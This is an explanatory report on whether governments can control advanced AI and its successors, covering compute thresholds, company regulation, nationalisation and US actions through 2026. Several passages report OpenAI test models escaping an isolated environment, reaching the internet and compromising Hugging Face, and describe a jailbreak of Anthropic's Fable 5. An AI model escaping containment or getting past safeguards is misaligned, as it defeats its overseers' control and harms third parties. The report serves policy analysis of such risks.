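# Can governments control advanced AI, and would that give them control of superintelligence?

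## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Governments regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) systems and companies that exist today. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, which by most accounts does not exist yet. Some people believe that a state that controls advanced AI will thereby control the superintelligence that grows out of it. Others call this hopeless, and a third group thinks it is true of only some kinds of control. The dispute affects which laws are worth passing now, because no government can inspect or license a superintelligence before someone builds one.

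George Ford Smith, a libertarian, bluntly rejected the claim early on in Mises Wire's *Can Government Regulate Artificial Super Intelligence?* Mises Wire belongs to the Mises Institute, an American non-profit that promotes the Austrian School of economics and opposes what it calls statism. Smith wrote the article two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump has since revoked the order, as he recalls in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

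Smith suspected that the order reflected a hope that if government can control AI, it will also control the "adult version" when that finally emerges. This report calls that idea the successor argument. Smith is guessing when he attributes it to governments, since he quotes Biden on the need to govern the technology but no official who claims that rules for present systems will bind a superintelligence.

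Smith thinks it is futile for governments to try to control AI and its descendants. He argues that a government might control human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a while, because such AI is quite capable of obedience. But he expects AI to move beyond human level because progress is exponential. He illustrates this with the tale of the rice on the chessboard, in which the number of grains doubles with each square, from one on the first to 2^63, about nine quintillion, on the sixty-fourth. The step from human level to superintelligence might therefore take only months, and a superintelligence need not be loyal to the state, or stay loyal if it starts that way. Smith asks how anyone can exercise caution with a technology that is smarter than they are and gets smarter every second.

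Smith also expects states to collapse under war, debt and fiat money before superintelligence arrives. If he were right, he would not need an argument about AI, so it is fairer to judge the rest of the article without that prediction. In the rest, he concedes that a state could control human-level AI for a time, but raises doubts about speed and loyalty. He supports the first doubt with a folk tale and the second with a comparison to growing up, both of which are weak evidence. The doubts still raise good questions, which people with no sympathy for his politics also ask.

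### What the state would be controlling

The AI systems that governments now worry about most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The standard for a frontier model rises as AI improves. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026), Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recalls that systems like Claude and ChatGPT struggled with basic arithmetic in April 2023. By November 2026, he was writing about frontier models that make prize-worthy mathematical discoveries in an afternoon.

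A developer makes such a model by training it. Software feeds the model enormous quantities of data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so a state has an obvious reason to guard or seize them.

Nobody writes out a model's behaviour line by line, so developers talk about alignment, the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A government could keep a model's weights secure and still have a badly aligned model. A successor is a later system built from an earlier one or with its help. Recursive self-improvement would occur if AI systems came to do the research that produces their own successors, and each generation did that research better than the last.

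### Washington's "Super Intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US government has used nearly the same word for AI in general. On 29 September President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". His stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the older name came into use, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. White House spokesperson Liz Huston told Newsweek that the government should use a name that reflects the technology's promise (Silverman 2026, *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*).

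For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" exactly as federal law defines artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026) summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would seem to include a spam filter. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties. The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to draft a new definition, which only Congress could enact. After the November midterm elections, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, but neither the commission nor the White House immediately explained how, according to The Straits Times' *Trump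 says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

The new usage makes the successor argument trivially true by definition. If all AI is Super Intelligence, a government that regulates spam filters already controls Super Intelligence. Officials now use the term this way. When the Justice Department launched a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to protect "critical SI technologies" from bad actors, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). He evidently meant the AI that American companies are developing today.

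Opponents in this debate can also mean different things by "superintelligence". On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", and the next day two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban it. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) concluded from the speech that Trump did not know the word had a specific meaning in the field.

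Hammond uses the term in a third way. He would reserve "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along several dimensions, and he advises the administration not to apply it to just any algorithm. He thinks today's frontier models already meet that standard, though he still speaks of "true Super Intelligence" as a prospect. Jowi Morales, in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), writes that the same models are nowhere near it. They may disagree more about the word than about the models, since Morales means AI that surpasses humans at every conceivable task, which is close to what Smith meant and what the successor argument is about.

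### Who defends a version of it

The officials whom Smith had in mind may never have made the argument. Other people have defended positions that lean on parts of it.

The most modest version of the claim is in Winter and Bullock (2026), *Radical Optionality*. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. They start from four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) within ten years. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Third, a technology with AI's military uses will inevitably require some government oversight. Fourth, the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

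Winter and Bullock infer from this that governments should hold back from heavy rules now and spend almost without limit on the capacity to make good ones later. Their measures include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing of models before release, definitions that officials can update faster than a statute, and security standards for model weights. They claim that a state that has learned to inspect present models will be better placed when stronger ones arrive, while a state that waits for unmistakable risks will probably have missed its chance. They do not say that today's rules would bind a superintelligence.

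They also argue, against libertarians, that a hands-off policy typically rests on an unstated doubt that AI will ever become very powerful, because hardly anyone would defend a free market in nuclear weapons. This argument works against people who expect AI to remain an ordinary industry, but not against Smith, who expects extremely powerful AI and concludes that regulation is futile.

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the US government bar private companies from working on transformative AI and put trillions of dollars into its own "AGI Manhattan Project", starting perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock write that he regards this as both necessary and inevitable. They are less sure, and compare a government that acted so late to a student who stays up all night before an exam.

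Expectations like Aschenbrenner's are based on the idea that states have strong reasons to take charge of any technology that could upset the balance of power, and ample means to do so inside their own borders once they take it seriously. Fewer separate projects would mean fewer chances of an accident or deliberate misuse. But a takeover would put enormous power in the hands of a few officials, and a race between governments could be more hostile than the present race between companies. Owning the laboratory would not by itself ensure that the resulting system did what the state wanted.

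Others want governments to control today's AI so that superintelligence is never built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, takes this position, and a bill with a similar aim reached Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution. Because a ban in one country would not be enough, the bill also commits the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

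The sponsors define superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do. Their definition covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that somebody could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover much of what others call AGI. When the bill was unveiled, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Winter and Bullock had already written in April that a treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance in the near future. They also think such bans are bad policy, partly because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

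Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence could act independently of human control, and Smith similarly doubts that it would be loyal. Smith infers that governments should give up, whereas Sanders infers that they should act before there is a superintelligence that could disobey them.

### Three senses of control

Much of this disagreement depends on what "control" means. It can mean deciding whether anyone builds a system, deciding who builds it and how, or determining what the system does once it exists. Smith's own metaphor distinguishes these meanings. Parents decide whether to have a child and have a large say in its upbringing, but they do not determine what the adult does.

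Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a similar distinction five months before Biden's order, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. They listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe separately, and called it an open research question. An inspectorate can halt a project or dictate its terms, but it cannot make a superintelligence safe if researchers do not know how.

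The three were also sceptical of an outright ban. They wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They led a company that hoped to build superintelligence, so their argument deserves some suspicion, but the difficulty is real and any ban has to address it.

The other proposals can be grouped in the same way. Sanders and Casar ask for the government to have the power to forbid AI development. Aschenbrenner expects the state to build advanced AI itself. Winter and Bullock want the state to have the information and capacity it needs before it chooses how to act. None of these by itself would let a government determine what a superintelligence does.

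### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the successor argument needs the following:

1. A state can control present AI systems.
2. It can see what developers are doing, and act on what it sees, at the speed of development.
3. Control of one generation of AI passes to its successors.
4. No route to superintelligence lies outside the state's reach.

If all four premises hold, a state that controls advanced AI will control the superintelligence that follows. If one fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent would be about 41 per cent confident that all four hold. The premises are surely not independent, because a state that monitors its laboratories closely is also more likely to learn of a rival project elsewhere, so the number only illustrates how quickly modest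 doubts add up.

Smith largely accepts that a state can control present systems, but attacks the claims about speed and succession. With their programme, Winter and Bullock are largely trying to make the premise about seeing and acting true before anything depends on it. Their warning about authoritarian states and OpenAI's remark about global surveillance both challenge the assumption that no route is out of reach.

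The answer can also depend on what "control" means. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had decided to build those models, had chosen how to train them and held their weights, but it did not determine what they did. If a government had taken over the company a week earlier, it could have ordered the staff to build nothing stronger. If they obeyed and nobody else built a successor, the government's control would have extended to stronger AI in the sense that Sanders and Casar care about. If it had let the work continue, it would have owned the next model just as OpenAI owned these, with no better assurance of how that model would behave.

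## What can a government take hold of?

To control AI, a state has to act on something that developers need or make. The main options are chips, the data centres that house them, companies, their staff, the weights of a finished model, and its release to the public. These differ in how much a government would learn by acting on them and what it could stop.

### Six places to act

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once. A government can keep a register of who owns these chips or ban their sale to certain buyers, as the United States has done with export controls on China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes more intrusive options. A chip might need a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews, and run slowly or not at all once the licence expires. Or manufacturers might limit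 how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside a fixed group, so that nobody could link enough of them to train a large model. A state that controls the chips can decide who is able to build frontier AI, or prevent anyone from building it by withholding the chips from everyone.

Data centres need permits, cooling and a lot of electricity, so a government can find most of them from public records and satellite images. It can also require companies that rent out computing power to identify their large customers and report very large jobs. Without such reports, it would know who had the capacity to train a frontier model but not who was training one, because the same buildings run other work and only the operator can tell the two apart. A government could stop a project by cutting off its power, regardless of who owned it.

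The companies know much more than an outsider could infer from a building. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Their paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) discusses what a government might ask of so few firms, from published test results to constant inspection. Through the companies, a state gets its best information and the most influence over how they build a system, and it can also order them not to build one.

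Weights are harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing and running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips. A government can set security standards for weights, forbid a developer to publish them, or seize them. But once someone steals the weights, or a developer releases an open-weight model that anyone may download, the government loses most of its control over who uses it.

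Governments can also refuse visas to researchers or vet those who handle secrets. According to Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, so a strict visa policy would hurt the country that adopted it. Sastry and colleagues think that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state may do to researchers. They also point out that staff can restrain a project themselves, as when protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract.

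Finally, a government can test a model before release and keep a dangerous one off the market. This determines who may use the model, but by then it exists, and its developer may already be using it inside the company, a practice called internal deployment. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face were still being tested. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that internal deployment might be riskier than public release, because a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and its own weights.

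None of these points lets a state directly determine what a system does, because that still depends on whether the developers know how to produce the behaviour the state wants.

### Why computing power is the favourite

Computing power, which people who work on AI policy usually call "compute", is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is the easiest of the three for a state to govern, and they give four reasons.

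Computing power is detectable because large clusters of chips use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like one Amazon's cloud business has announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever has the chips can also keep others from using them, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, nobody can keep others from using it, and any number of people can use it at once. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

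Compute is quantifiable too, since an official can count chips and look up how fast they are, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Few companies supply it. At the time of the study, TSMC alone made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could make, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The study rated compute high on all four properties, and none of the other inputs came close. These market shares are nearly three years old and could change, but new suppliers need many years and billions of dollars to enter some parts of this chain.

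A state would gain little by controlling compute if developers could do without it. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Most of this growth came from developers buying more chips, since the compute a dollar could buy grew much more slowly. They bought more because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

The same study warns that an authority that can switch off chips can use that power against political opponents, and that hackers might steal it. One of the proposals would split the power to start a very large training run among several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. But each party could then veto useful research as well as dangerous research.

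### Counting operations

Most laws that use compute measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

A rule of thumb gives the total. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's weights) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For an imaginary model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to

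6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This model would exceed the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the Act's rules for the largest models would apply to it. It would not reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state laws. To reach that threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

A regulator can compare such a figure with a company's hardware. If each chip in a cluster of 20,000 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster does 8 × 10^18 a second and needs about 52 days to train the imaginary model. A company with a tenth as many chips would need almost a year and a half. So an official who knows the size of a cluster can estimate roughly what its owner could train by a given date, and can ask questions before the run starts.

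A compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP serves as a filter, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at either level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that governments not treat a threshold as an end in itself and that they provide a way to update it. Because the filter exempts nearly everyone, the newsletter Transformer defended it in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* as the best way to keep the burden of regulation down. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and each does so only once or twice a year.

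### How the threshold slips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, it will require about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, which is below even the European threshold. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will require about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP by then.

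Researchers disagree on the rate. An older estimate, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, was a factor of about three a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Its main method gives a factor of about six a year, and a more direct comparison of models gives about ten, with individual results from 2 to 400. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. It reports a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the lines are combined, and forecasts about 20 for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews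 most of this work and gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute after three years for a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today | Time until it costs 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, main method) | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
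| 20× (MIRI, expectation) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

These estimates are based on limited data because companies often do not disclose their training compute. But even at the slowest rate in the table, within a few years a fixed threshold would no longer catch every model above a certain level of capability.

Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and needed 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation lets developers follow the leaders cheaply, but Epoch AI notes that it does not give them capabilities beyond those of the best existing model.

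A different problem is that models can also gain capability from compute used after training. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight for each. That would track capability better, but a regulator cannot know before release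 how long customers will let a model run.

Even training compute is hard to define. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, for proposing to leave discarded branches of a training run out of the count, because developers could then hide much of their work from regulators. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a model above the threshold that discovers a far more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. They ask whether the law should cover the successor because of its origin, and whether it matters if human researchers did half of the work. A legislature could answer either way, but a rule that only counts FLOP would not cover the successor.

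### The frontier still needs the largest clusters

Defenders of compute governance reply that efficiency helps the leaders as well. If one developer can use 10^26 FLOP and another 10^24, methods that are six times as efficient let both do six times as much, and the first is still a hundred times ahead. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which falls every year, from the cost of reaching the frontier, which has risen. As long as more compute makes better models, the most capable ones will probably come from the few owners of very large clusters. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts, as the type of site used for GPT-4 probably did. The largest sites have grown since.

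Research on algorithms gives this reply some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, so the developers with the most compute may gain the most from such an advance. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the study extrapolates to runs about 100,000 times as large. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances also took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A state that restricted compute might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that undermines its threshold.

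However, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues that if AI systems could improve their own software fast enough, limits on hardware would no longer prevent very rapid progress.

The reply also concerns only who is ahead, whereas superintelligence is a fixed level of capability, however high. A state that controls the largest clusters may well be able to decide who reaches that level first. But if methods keep improving, smaller clusters will later be enough to reach it, and the state will find it harder to control whether anyone else builds a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban conclude that governments should act while frontier AI still needs so many chips. *Isn't this handing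 too much power to governments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, concedes that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development, unless governments also restrict research into chips and algorithms.

### Rules for models, rules for developers

Because training compute is an unreliable guide, Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI to finance, where products change quickly and the state supervises the bank. AI is unlike medicines, they argue, which change slowly enough for the state to approve them one at a time.

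Such a law could cover risks that a rule about models misses. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might own a very capable AI agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. The danger would come from using the two together. The law also would not have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when companies constantly adjust the old ones. It could require a covered company to report regularly what capabilities it has found in any of its systems.

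A company might try to escape by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts have long dealt with this tactic in banking and labour law, and it would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about dangerous capabilities spreading to developers that spend far less than $1 billion, and they admit they have no very good answer. The efficiency estimates make this a serious gap. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, training that uses $1 billion of compute today would use about $1 million of it in three years, at constant prices.

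They also consider a mixed design, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under supervision. That would cover a lower-spending developer that still trains on a large scale, but it would bring back the problems of counting compute.

Either kind of trigger can lead to light or heavy duties. A covered company might only have to publish its safety tests, or it might have to appoint a chief risk officer and hire independent auditors. At the strict end, the state could treat a laboratory like a nuclear power station, with an operating licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearance for staff.

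*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a form of licensing in which only developers that accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Access to the newest chips could also depend on accepting oversight. Ball opposes a licensing body modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He doubts that one agency could deal with every risk of such a general technology, expects the industry and its enemies to put political pressure on it, and thinks it would concentrate too much power. The objection about scope is the weakest, because a licence could cover only a few severe risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, which he also wants companies to be open about. The concentration of power is a harder problem, and state ownership of the laboratories would make it worse.

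### State ownership

A regulator depends on what companies tell it and on what its inspectors understand. A state that ran the project itself would employ the experts, set the security rules for the weights, and could stop work without going to court. This is the practical case for a government project like the one Aschenbrenner expects. Supporters also object to leaving such decisions to private owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely.

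Ball was responding to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. He accepts that such a model is partly a weapon but says it is also business software, and he thinks America and its allies will stay ahead only if companies throughout the economy can use it. A state project might be unable to employ the foreigners the laboratories rely on. It would also need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, from taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres. He prefers national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and private organisations that check the companies' safety claims from inside.

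His points about staff and money are strong objections to any state project. The one about diffusion would carry less weight with someone who thinks superintelligence is a few years away and wants as few people as possible to have it.

Governments may also gain some control of a company without taking it over. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun in this sense, through equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts and security vetoes. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would use its votes and an equal number of board seats to block harmful decisions, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. Trump showed interest in public stakes that month and said that he and Sanders were not far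 apart on the economics, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*. OpenAI has suggested a stake of 5 per cent, worth about $43 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

These plans would give the state very different powers. With half the board, it could stop a training run or insist on different safety measures. A 5 per cent stake would give it a share of the profits but little say over what the company builds. The publisher Steve Forbes objects that any state ownership blurs the line between the regulator and the companies it regulates. Even with a small stake, the state would lose money when its regulator held back a profitable model.

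## What have governments done to control the models that exist?

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government's actions are the best evidence on whether a state can control present AI systems. Between October 2023 and December 2026, the government acted mainly through the president and his departments, using laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

### Biden's reporting rules

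Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required the Commerce Department to demand regular reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intended to. This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. The company had to describe its current and planned training, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over its safety test results.

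Until the department worked out better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report the location and power of any computing cluster that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to finish a run of 10^26 in about twelve days. Officials would have known who planned to train such a model and which sites could do it quickly, but the reporting rules did not let them refuse permission.

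By July 2024 the administration had used the Act to make companies report their safety measures, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* (2024). Sixteen companies had also signed separate voluntary commitments, which included testing their models' security. After Trump won the election that November, a reporter asked all sixteen whether they would keep these commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024).

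Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (PPC Land, 2026). The order had lasted less than fifteen months. On 23 January he told officials to end everything the previous administration had done to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A president can create or abolish this kind of oversight without Congress.

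### Voluntary testing

At first the new administration believed that leaving companies alone was the surest way to beat China. It became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement caused alarm in Washington. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

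Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

That order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and its director bases the decision on classified tests of a model's hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with officials to choose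 those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that the section setting out this process does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The government avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold by testing for an ability, since a small, efficient model that hacks well would still count. But the definition would exclude a model that was dangerous only in some other way, such as by helping to design a pathogen.

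Voluntary testing predates the June order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements with developers to examine models before release, under a process that began under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave an intelligence agency the job of setting the threshold and the government a part in choosing a model's first users. Officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

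### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. It was a version of the company's strongest model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the public. Only organisations Anthropic had vetted could use Mythos 5 itself.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred every foreign national from both models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

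The government had used export controls, which it had previously applied to AI chips. The Indian Express (2026) calls this the first major case in which the United States used export controls directly against AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans.

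The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, one of the company's biggest investors, had alerted the government, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, and outsiders had no government account to compare with the company's.

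Anthropic also objected to the standard the directive implied. It suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that recalled a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against a general rule, but it is weaker if officials thought Fable 5's underlying hacking ability made even a narrow jailbreak unusually dangerous. Officials did not publicly make that case.

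In the weeks before Fable 5's release, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic to attack the model's safeguards. Yet the US government intervened three days after the launch. Early access lets officials look for problems, but it does not guarantee that they will find them or agree with the developer on which ones matter.

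On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. These organisations run and defend critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted by The Indian Express. The company introduced new classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block harmful hacking. Until it had refined them, some ordinary coding work would go to an older model.

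*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* takes the reversal as a sign that the ban was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got better safeguards and a promise about later models, so the ban could equally have worked as a threat.

### A request to OpenAI and a quarrel with Anthropic

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its new model GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Officials may not have needed a formal order, because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best products overnight.

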